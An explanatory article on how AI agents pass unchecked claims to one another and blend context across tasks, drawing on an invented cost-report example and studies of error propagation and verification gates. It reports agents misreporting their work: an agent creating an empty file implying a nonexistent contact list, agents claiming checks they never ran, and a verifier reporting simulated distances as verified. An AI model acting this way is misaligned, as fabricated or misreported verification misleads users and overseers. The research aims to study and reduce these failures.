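# Unverified trust between AI agents and the blending of context across tasks

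## How agents exchange messages and keep context

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop in which it plans, acts through tools such as a web search or a file editor, and observes the results. It works for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is. Agents increasingly pass work to one another and keep running from one task to the next, which leads to two faults. Unverified trust means that an agent uses another agent's output without checking it against anything independent of that other agent. Context blending means that material from one task or user wrongly influences how an agent handles another. In both cases, an agent uses text outside the conditions under which it was correct. Both faults begin with the simple way agents store and exchange text.

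### The agent loop and the context window

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's loop into three repeating steps: plan, act and observe. The model plans. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcome back as new input.

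Anthropic's developer documentation *How the agent loop works* describes how a model handles a request to fix a program that fails its tests. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model then asks for two files and gets their contents. It writes a correction and runs the tests again, and they pass. The loop ends when the model sends a message that doesn't request a tool.

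Every one of those results stays in the context window, which is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. The window also holds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far, and it does not reset between turns. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, wrote the step as an update rule. Let h(t) be the agent's history at step t, a(t) the action it chooses on the strength of that history, and o(t) what the environment returns. Then

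h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

where ⊕ means "append". Nothing in the rule tests whether o(t) is true, or marks the task to which it belongs. A developer who wants either has to add it.

Context windows can also fill up. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) built a research agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had to read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 tokens in total (a token is a word or part of one). Models start to recall a window's contents less accurately well before it is full. One remedy is to clear old tool results and leave only a note that the agent asked for them. Another is compaction, which replaces the older conversation with a summary. Because the summary is "lossy by design", it can keep a rule but drop the sentence that limited it, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive.

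### Sessions and memory

A session is one continuing run of an agent, in which earlier text stays available. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that each new session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window. But the program saves every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer. Users can resume an old session and get the earlier conversation back, so a session can continue after the program is closed.

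Memory is text or files that an agent keeps outside the context window and brings back later. In Claude Code, the user writes a file of instructions, and the agent keeps its own notes in a separate store. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes, whichever comes first. In Isabella He's example, a research agent learns in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate and can build on that finding in the next.

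The killifish fact is true no matter who asks, but most of what an agent writes down applies more narrowly, such as one user's preference or a price for one month. The scope of a piece of information is the task, user and period for which it holds. Its provenance is the record of where it came from, who wrote it and on what evidence. A plain note doesn't include its scope or provenance unless someone adds them.

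### What happens at a hand-off

A hand-off is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Software copies text that one model has written into the context window of another. The copied text could contain a line that looks like user input, so Claude Code scans a helper agent's final message before the main agent reads it, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. If a line begins with a marker that opens the user's turn, the program inserts a backslash so that the line cannot be mistaken for something the user typed. The scan never removes or rewords the helper's text, and it does not check whether the text is true.

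How much text one agent passes to another depends on the design. An ordinary helper in Claude Code starts without the main agent's conversation. It has its own instructions and usually some project files, but the main agent can pass it only a single prompt. The helper returns only its final message, not its searches or the files it read. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes the opposite default: the receiving agent sees the entire earlier conversation unless the developer adds a filter. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends handoffs when a specialist should take over the reply to the user, and using the specialist as a tool when a manager agent stays in charge.

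A narrow hand-off tends towards unverified trust, because the receiver gets a conclusion without the evidence for it. Kim and colleagues count this loss of information among the drawbacks of working in teams, since agents have to compress what they know into messages. A wide hand-off tends towards blended context, because it passes on the evidence along with everything else in the conversation, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

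Developers can also use a structured hand-off, in which a message must fit a fixed set of named fields, such as company, cost category, amount and year. This gives them a natural place for a gate, a check that can stop or correct a message before the next agent reads it. In some hand-offs, one agent saves a file and another opens it later, without any message. Reid and colleagues count this as a link between agents like any other.

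### Four arrangements

In a chain, agents work in a fixed order, each working on the previous agent's output. An orchestrator divides a task among other agents and collects their results; these workers usually have no contact with each other. In a peer discussion, agents read one another's answers over several rounds and try to agree on one. Parallel workers work on a task separately, and a final step merges their answers. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, this step joined the answers without comparing them.

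Real systems mix these forms, and developers can use ready-made versions of them. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes all four, along with a pattern in which agents transfer control to each other as the conversation requires. *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that these patterns were stable in both programming environments the framework supports.

When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups in mid-2026, they found few organisations that deliberately connected agents to one another, although the means to do so were available. The main exceptions were programming tools, where an orchestrator starts workers for parts of a job, and tightly limited customer services, where one agent routes a query to a specialist. The customer services usually passed on the whole original request with the query, which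 leaves less room for misunderstanding.

### A cost report for two companies

An invented example shows both faults. An accounting firm runs three agents in a chain. The extraction agent reads a company's accounts and lists its costs, the analysis agent works out totals and shares, and the writing agent drafts a report. The first client, a large manufacturer called Alder, wants every figure in its report rounded to the nearest million pounds. The firm then asks the same agents, in the same session, for a report on Birch, a small company with a different owner. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

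| | Alder: accounts | Alder: report | Birch: accounts | Birch: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 42 | 42 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Premises | 13 | 31 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Materials | 25 | 25 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 98 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Premises as share of total | 16% | 32% | 17% | 0% |

In the Alder job, the extraction agent swaps two digits in one table cell, writing 31 for 13. The analysis agent adds up the figures correctly and finds that premises take 32% of costs, twice the true share. The writing agent then advises Alder to look for cheaper buildings. Both later agents do their own steps properly, but neither opens the accounts.

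The Birch job goes wrong although the extraction agent copies every figure correctly. Alder's request is still in the writing agent's context window, so the agent rounds to the nearest million again. Birch's premises cost of £400,000 rounds to zero, and the owner reads that the company has no premises cost. This is contamination, context blending that makes a later result wrong. If the writing agent had instead compared Birch's rent with Alder's, Birch's owner would have read another client's private figures. That would be disclosure, context blending that reveals information to someone who should not have it.

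In both jobs, text carried over without the conditions that made it right. The instruction "Round to the nearest million" was correct for a company of Alder's size and a client who had asked for it, but it stayed in the context window after that client's job ended. The 31 fits this pattern less well because it was never right. Still, a cost figure is usable only if it matches the accounts, and the hand-off included the number but not the accounts.

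### Verification, authentication and authorisation

"Can this message be trusted?" covers three separate questions, and a system can answer one of them well while it ignores the others.

Verification tests whether the content of a message is correct. In the Alder job, that means opening the accounts and comparing the premises figure with the printed one. Checking the sum would not be enough, because 42, 31 and 25 do add up to 98.

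Authentication establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. A digital signature on the list of costs could prove that the list came from the extraction agent and arrived intact. The wrong figure would still pass this check, because the extraction agent did write 31.

Authorisation establishes that the principal permits the requested action. Suppose the writing agent asks a mail agent to send the finished report to Alder's bank. Even if the report is accurate and the request is genuine, Alder may not have agreed to show its costs to the bank. Reid and colleagues add that when agents can start other agents, someone must also decide how much authority each new agent receives, which is generally part of what its parent holds.

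All three checks could miss the rounding rule, because Alder did ask for it, its wording is unchanged, and rounding a number requires no permission. To catch it, a check would have to establish whom the rule applies to, or compare Birch's finished report with Birch's accounts.

### Why developers divide work and keep context

Given these hazards, using one agent with a clean context window for each job is often the sensible choice. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* observes that developers often use several agents where one would perform better, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises them to start with the simplest pattern that could work. But there are good reasons to divide a job among several agents. Workers can run at the same time, so the job takes as long as its slowest part. Each worker can have specialised instructions and only the tools it needs.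 For example, a reviewer that can read files but not edit them cannot damage them by accident. The main agent's context window also stays free of everything the workers had to read.

In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 with workers running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the single agent searched one step at a time and failed to find the answer. Multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for agents in general. The test result somewhat overstates the benefit of teamwork, because Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to the extra tokens.

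Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same computing budget. They used models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 generations, which newer ones have since replaced. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On a planning game set in Minecraft, parallel workers lowered the average score from 0.568 to 0.170, a loss of 70%. Financial questions can be split into parts that agents research separately. In the game, each move depends on the one before, and the teams used their budget on messages about steps that a single agent took directly. So even with equal computing, whether dividing the work helps depends on the task.

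Without saved context, an agent has to reread the same files and its user has to repeat the same preferences at the start of every job. The rounding rule was worth keeping because, if the accounting firm's next job had been another report for Alder, the client would have been annoyed to have to ask for it twice.

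## Why an agent accepts what another agent tells it

In the Alder job, the analysis agent received a list of costs that gave premises as 31 instead of 13. Its input consisted of its own instructions, a request for totals and shares, and the extraction agent's list. It couldn't see the page of accounts, or whether the extraction agent had been unsure between two readings of a blurred cell. It calculated from the list and reported that premises take 32% of costs, which looks like a finding rather than a copied number.

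The analysis agent relied on the list without ever deciding to trust it, because a language model continues from whatever text is in its context window. Unless something in that text suggests that a figure is wrong, the model builds on it as readily as on a correct one. Several features of models and of hand-offs between agents make this the usual result.

### The source is only more text

A developer can label a message with its sender and the sender's reliability, but the label is also text, and models use it erratically. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor with a stated accuracy had picked a certain option. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its pick should change nothing. If it is right 0% of the time, its pick is a reason to choose another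 option. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's option in both cases, and they moved further at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%.

Some models follow a source more often when they are told it is more accurate. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested this with a source that always gave a wrong answer, but that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at the lowest setting and 58.6% at the highest. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed. It's often sensible to follow a source that is right 90% of the time, so the high rates don't prove that a model trusts too much. But the differences between models mean that a developer can't assume the same label will have the same effect on two of them.

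Telling a model to ignore a source works only partly. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a topic from two sources under instructions to disregard the unreliable one. The unreliable source still influenced between 9% and 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the model and the pair of sources. Newer models have since replaced all three.

*PCM* (2026) points out that two common standards for agent messages, Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, specify how software frames, addresses and transports a message, but not whether the receiver should believe it. Even with a valid signature, a report that a job succeeded is still an unverified claim by the sender.

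### Evidence and doubts drop out

A model may rate two options almost equally but report only the winner, so a near-tie and a firm conclusion can produce the same text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the format adds to the problem, because a filled-in field looks validated and a fluent answer looks reasoned.

Researchers tested part of this argument on Qwen-1.5B, a very small model. They drew several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the spread of meanings to measure the model's uncertainty. Then they compared how well they could recover that uncertainty from the answer alone, from a confidence score, from a written statement of doubt and from the model's internal activations. The activations worked best, but passing them on requires access to the sending model's internals and a receiver that can use them, which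 rules out many commercial systems.

A confidence score is easier to send, but *LProp* (2026) notes that it omits the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the claim. If the extraction agent had written "31, 60% confident", the analysis agent would have had a reason for caution but would not have known that the other reading was 13.

Even when a sender states its doubts, the next agent's summary often leaves them out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a short news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. About half of the hedges were gone after one relay, while the name of the city always survived. A councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could reach the next agent as a plain statement, or not at all. Over many relays, the model also toned down very assertive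 texts, until guesses and certainties arrived in much the same moderate tone and a receiver couldn't learn much from it.

How much gets lost depends on how short the message has to be. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise workplace conversations for another agent. They scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary kept the facts needed for the task, and how well it kept the phrases that qualified those facts, such as "not confirmed", a note of who said it, or a limit on who may hear it.

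| Model | Qualifying phrases, ordinary summary | Qualifying phrases, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

With more room, the models kept most of the qualifications. Under the 25-word limit, they dropped between a quarter and two fifths of them entirely but almost never dropped a fact. The researchers tested whether models drop qualifications because they treat them as commentary. Relabelling the qualifications as instructions changed the scores by at most 0.07 in either direction, so the reason is still unknown.

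How often signs of doubt are lost also depends on the source of the claim. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of notes that agents had saved to memory, in which 55% of those based on hearsay in conversation lost the signs that the claim was hearsay, compared with 7% of those based on business email. The sender also sometimes overstates the evidence from the start. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents frequently write conclusions that are simpler than their cited sources support.

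### Missing documents and a habit of helping

A receiver could make up for a poor message by going back to the original documents, but it often doesn't have them. The analysis agent can judge only whether a figure looks plausible, and 32% for premises is not absurd for a manufacturer. In judging this, the agent makes a new guess about the risk without learning what the sender knew.

The receiving agent could also ask for missing details. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an assistant passes on a request for a flight to Sydney without a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right. Nothing in the message contradicts this assumption, so the agent books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

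Training may add to this tendency. Developers train models to be agreeable and useful to a single user, and a helper agent receives its task from another agent as a prompt, much as it would from a person. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list, rather than replying that there was no such list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. The case fits the explanation from training but can't show that training was the cause, because a model might do the same simply because the request presupposed a list.

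The last cause is how developers divide the work among agents. Each agent checks its own step, if it checks anything, and no agent compares the final result with the user's request. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that missing documents are not the main problem, so giving every agent more to read would not be enough. The study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, step by step. The runs came from two public collections released in 2025, so they predate current models. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts, and the remaining seven came from a mixture of systems.

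For each run, the study identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the two main systems, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. In 42% of all runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed, and in 11%, it misread or dropped something it had observed. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

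In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

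An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Only three of those flags came from an agent other than the one that had erred or its orchestrator. The system responded to the error in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

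CaptainAgent also shows the task verification gap. In 20% of its runs, the manager gave the team a garbled or substituted version of the task at the start. The team could then solve the wrong problem and verify that solution.

A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no measure of agreement between human annotators, but they could compare Claude's results with existing human labels for 88 runs. Those labels mark the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude was looking for the first step that went wrong, so some differences are to be expected. The two matched exactly in 40 runs and to within one step in 52. Claude placed the origin earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. This supports the claim that errors enter early, but it does little to check the evidence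 and response figures, which had no human labels.

A larger limitation is that the sample contains only failures. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects the error, the run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. So the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, and it is unsurprising that no response in a failed run fully repaired the error. Not every failure came from agents trusting each other, either. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

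The study shows that in most of these failures, some agent had the evidence it needed and didn't use it. By the annotator's estimate, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures, more than any other remedy considered, but nobody has rerun the tasks with such a judge. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others it would have followed the same bad plan again.

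### Three outcomes at a hand-off

Whether making receivers more suspicious helps depends on how they treat correct messages as well as wrong ones. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a hand-off can matter. The receiver may adopt the sender's error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

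Some earlier methods assumed that a riskier sender could only make the receiver riskier. The new method, Interaction-Effect Propagation, allows for all three outcomes. After a run is complete, it estimates the probability that each agent's answer is wrong. It starts with a score b for the receiver alone, based on signs of uncertainty such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being wrong to the chance of being right.

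Next, a text encoder turns the task, the two agents' roles and both of their messages into numbers. A small network uses these to estimate two effects on the receiver's log-odds of error: d₀ if the sender was right, and d₁ if the sender was wrong. A positive d₁ fits a receiver that adopted an error, and a negative d₁ fits one that corrected it. A positive d₀ points to a correct answer overturned. Since the method doesn't know whether the sender was right, it weights the two effects by r, the sender's own estimated risk:

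d = (1 − r) · d₀ + r · d₁

risk of the receiver = σ(b + d)

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Suppose b is −1, which is a 27% risk. If r is 0.4, d₀ is −0.5 and d₁ is 2, then d is 0.5 and the receiver's risk rises to 38%. With several senders, the method adds up their effects. It then uses the receiver's risk as r for the next agent along.

Ganguly and colleagues tested this on teams of four agents running small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on questions about mathematics, medicine and web content. They measured how often the method gives a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored about 0.05 higher on average than an established one. Its scores on the mathematics and medical questions ranged from 0.49 to 0.89. On medical questions where the sender had been right, it scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.88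 for the three model sizes at telling wrong receivers from right ones. So receivers do go wrong after correct messages, and the exchange often contains signs of it.

The method can't screen messages before the receiver replies in its present form, because it needs the reply to score the exchange. The effects it learns are also associations, which may not be causal.

The third outcome explains why general suspicion is no remedy. Let p be the share of messages that are correct, c the share of wrong messages that the receiver corrects, and o the share of correct messages that it overturns. Suspicion improves the result only if

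(1 − p) · c > p · o

If 90 of a sender's 100 messages are correct, a suspicious receiver that fixes half of the ten errors gains five correct answers. If it also overturns one in ten of the correct messages, it loses nine, and the total falls from 90 to 86. To improve the total, the receiver has to correct wrong messages at more than nine times the rate at which it overturns correct ones. The receiver has to be more selective about what it doubts when the sender is more accurate.

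### Scoring a message from inside the model

One way to be selective is to look at how a model processes a message internally. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, developed a method called A-Trust that uses the model's attention. As a language model reads, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to what comes next. For a message of n tokens with weights a₁ to aₙ, A-Trust takes the geometric mean:

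A = (a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)^(1/n)

It does this for every head in every layer and then averages the results over the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model He and colleagues mainly used, this gives 32 numbers per message, one for each head position. Six simple statistical models then convert these into probabilities that the message fails on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or quality of language. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

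The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages to train these models. Each faulty message broke exactly one of the six criteria. Faulty messages generally drew more attention than sound ones, and different faults activated different attention heads.

He and colleagues then had attackers corrupt messages in teams of four or six agents. A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of the corrupted messages, depending on the task, the attack and the arrangement of the team. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught between 50% and 68% and took about 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust. In one test on physics questions, an attack raised the team's error rate from 40% to 75%, and A-Trust reduced it to 49%. The comparison with GPT-4o somewhat favours A-Trust, which learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4o had only a prompt.

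A-Trust also blocked some good messages. It flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the team answered correctly without an attack. The team's overall error rate without an attack rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and the top of that range is above the 2% that He and colleagues mention in their summary of the results. A system that rarely faces an attack could lose more from the filter than it gains.

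The method is weakest on factual accuracy. At the chosen threshold, it caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of true ones. For the other five criteria, it flagged 2% to 10% of sound messages. He and colleagues therefore send doubtful cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with a Google search. The method also needs a model whose attention weights can be inspected, but the agents can run on a different model. Llama 3.1 8B caught about 80% of corrupted messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o.

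All the attacks were deliberate, and an honest mistake may look quite different from sabotage. Alder's list of costs was clear, relevant, consistent and well written. Only the factual score could have caught the 31, but neither Llama's attention weights nor a Google search contains a private company's accounts.

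## How an error travels along a chain of agents

The wrong premises figure entered the Alder job at the first of three steps, and neither later agent removed it. Errors can enter at more points in a longer job, but developers can add checks to stop them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) combines these two opposing effects in a short formula.

Suppose a job has n subtasks, each subtask goes wrong with probability p, and a check catches a share d of the errors. A given subtask then leaves an undetected error with probability p(1 − d). The job succeeds only if none of the n subtasks does so:

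P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If a job has five subtasks, each with a 10% chance of error, and nothing checks them, the job fails 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. A check that catches three quarters of the errors lowers the chance of an uncaught error to 2.5% per subtask and the failure rate to 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. With the same check, a job of 20 subtasks fails about as often (40%) as an unchecked job of five.

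The formula holds only if errors in different subtasks are independent, the check works equally well everywhere, and any error that gets past it spoils the whole job. Agents that read the same material can easily break the first condition. In the extreme case, one misprinted page makes all five subtasks go wrong together 10% of the time, and none goes wrong otherwise. The unchecked job then fails 10% of the time instead of 41%, but when it fails, no agent has a correct version that could expose the mistake.

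In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) arranged agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote, and asked them questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents ran on three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate when there was no error, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

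So teams often withstand an error that only one agent has read, and the 41% is too pessimistic for them. But the losses were small partly because some teams were already weak, and an error can't spoil an answer that would have been wrong anyway. In one arrangement, the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 38% of questions correctly before anyone added an error.

### From a figure to a conclusion

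A strict chain has fewer chances to correct errors, because each agent sees only what the previous one wrote. Singh and Pawar built such a chain for financial analysis in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. None of the last three can open the filings. In the first experiment, all four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since replaced.

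The chain worked through 140 questions about real filings. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher gives it as $71.2 billion. The analyst compares this with the previous year and calculates a rise of 8.3%. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and suggests that supply chain disruptions were the reason. The reviewer finds the reasoning sound because the figure, the percentage and the explanation are consistent with each other.

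Each step makes the error harder to detect. Anyone with the filing can check the first figure, but checking the 8.3% also requires the previous year's cost and the calculation. The remark about supply chains gives a cause for an increase calculated from a false number, so a reader could dispute the cause without questioning the number.

Singh and Pawar tested two ways of finding the altered figures in each agent's output. One was GPT-4o acting as a financial auditor, with no access to the correct figures. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values, including those in the researcher's unaltered output.

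| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Error detection fell most between the researcher and the analyst, where raw figures became calculations. It hardly changed between the writer and the reviewer, who mostly edited the text.

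Without the filings, GPT-4o could judge only whether a figure looked plausible. Four other models tried the same task on the researcher's output, where detection is easiest. Their detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. They found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could plausibly be 20% higher. Singh and Pawar conclude that such a judge has a structural limit on what it can find. Testing five models isn't enough to establish where that limit lies, and the strongest did much better than GPT-4o. But without other evidence, no model can identify a wrong number that is perfectly plausible.

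The rates for GPT-4o call for some caution because Singh and Pawar report no false-alarm rate for it, and a judge that flags almost everything would also find most of the altered figures.

Detection also falls partly because some altered figures drop out of the text. In a later experiment with another model, 92.2% of the altered figures were still present after the analyst's step, 65.9% after the writer's and 60.7% at the end, although nobody had checked anything. A short report leaves out many numbers, and a judge can't flag a number that isn't there. The report may still be wrong, because a percentage or conclusion based on an altered figure can remain after the figure itself is gone.

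Singh and Pawar argue that these rewrites destroy the information needed to verify the original claim. Their results suggest that this is too strong, because their program still found 67.1% of the altered figures in the reviewer's output. In the Boeing example, the writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion, so a reader with the filing can look it up.

### Checks at the end and along the way

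The later experiment tested where to put a check in a chain of agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first chain had no check. In the second, a program compared the finished report with reference values. In the third, the same kind of program ran as a gate after every agent. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a note with the correct one for the next agent.

| | No check | Final check | Gates at every hand-off |
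|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

From this, Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". But the comparison doesn't isolate timing. Errors caught at the gates could still be corrected, whereas the final check could only record errors because no agent came after it. The 2.3-point difference between the first two chains is therefore probably chance variation between runs. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the writer with the same notes, but Singh and Pawar didn't try this.

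The quality scores show the same problem. The second chain scored 0.28 higher than the first, even though a final check that changes nothing shouldn't improve the writing. The chain with gates scored 0.23 lower than the first, a smaller difference, so the gates may not have reduced quality at all. The scores also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well.

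A larger limitation is that the gates compared figures with reference values that came with the test questions, and only one of their 266 interventions was mistaken. The accounting firm has Alder's accounts, but it uses the extraction agent because nobody has yet turned them into a reliable table. The 16.2% is therefore close to a best case for this kind of gate. A later section covers checks that don't need reference values. Singh and Pawar also didn't test errors below 5%, and their gates allowed a difference of 2%, so very small errors would have passed.

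The next agent didn't always use the correct figure, even when a note provided it. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the report contained neither the false figure nor the correct one.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to put the first gate directly after the researcher, where it caught 75.4% of the altered figures. This is sensible, because a raw figure is easiest to compare with a source. But catching a figure didn't immediately remove it. After the first gate, 70.2% of the altered figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. In some of these cases, the analyst may have quoted the false figure next to the correction. The larger drop came in the writer's output, where 24.6% remained, compared with 65.9% without checks. No chain had only the first gate, so the experiment can't show how well that gate would work alone.

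### Why three gates caught little more than one

Singh and Pawar also use the gates to predict how many errors survive a chain. The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so the shares that escaped were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to gates that missed figures because of rounding or format changes. A more basic problem is that the multiplication is valid only if the second rate describes errors that had already escaped the first gate, and the third describes errors that had escaped both.

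The confidence intervals suggest that the rates were measured on all 346 errors, not just on those that escaped earlier gates. For a rate r measured on m errors, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m) on either side. If the second gate's 51.7% referred only to the 85 errors that escaped the first gate, its interval would extend almost 11 points each way. The published interval runs from 46.2% to 57.2%, or 5.5 points each way, which fits a rate measured on all 346.

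The gates therefore catch many of the same errors. The first gate caught 261. The second flagged about 179, but the second and third together added only five that the first had missed, for a total of 266. All three gates missed the other 80 errors, or 23.1%, more than twice the 10.6% from the multiplication.

An error that escaped the first gate had a 94% chance of escaping the other two. Multiplying the later rates would give 43%. All three gates used the same method, so if one couldn't match a figure because of its format, the others probably couldn't either. The survival rate of 16.2% is lower than 23.1%, presumably because some of the uncaught figures dropped out of the text on their own, as they did in the unchecked chain.

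When a developer repeats a check, the benefit depends on whether the copies miss the same errors. Three independent checks that each catch 75% of errors would together let through only 1.6%. If all three miss the same errors, they let through 25%, the same as a single check. A different kind of check may therefore add more than another copy of the same one, even if it catches fewer errors overall.

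Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which an error's next state depends only on its present one. The overlap suggests that the error's history matters too. Ganguly and colleagues found modest support for this in chains of small Qwen3 models, where their method scored about 0.03 higher when it included risk from earlier agents than when it used only the immediate sender's own risk.

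### Chains in which later agents remove errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) found that unsupported claims became less common along a chain. The study ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The agents wrote about ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and vaccines. Nobody planted errors in these runs, so the study followed mistakes the models made themselves.

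Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into individual factual claims. They compared the claims with reference facts, used a language model to judge them, and combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 |
| Hallucination score, three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy, two agents | 0.795 | 0.790 |
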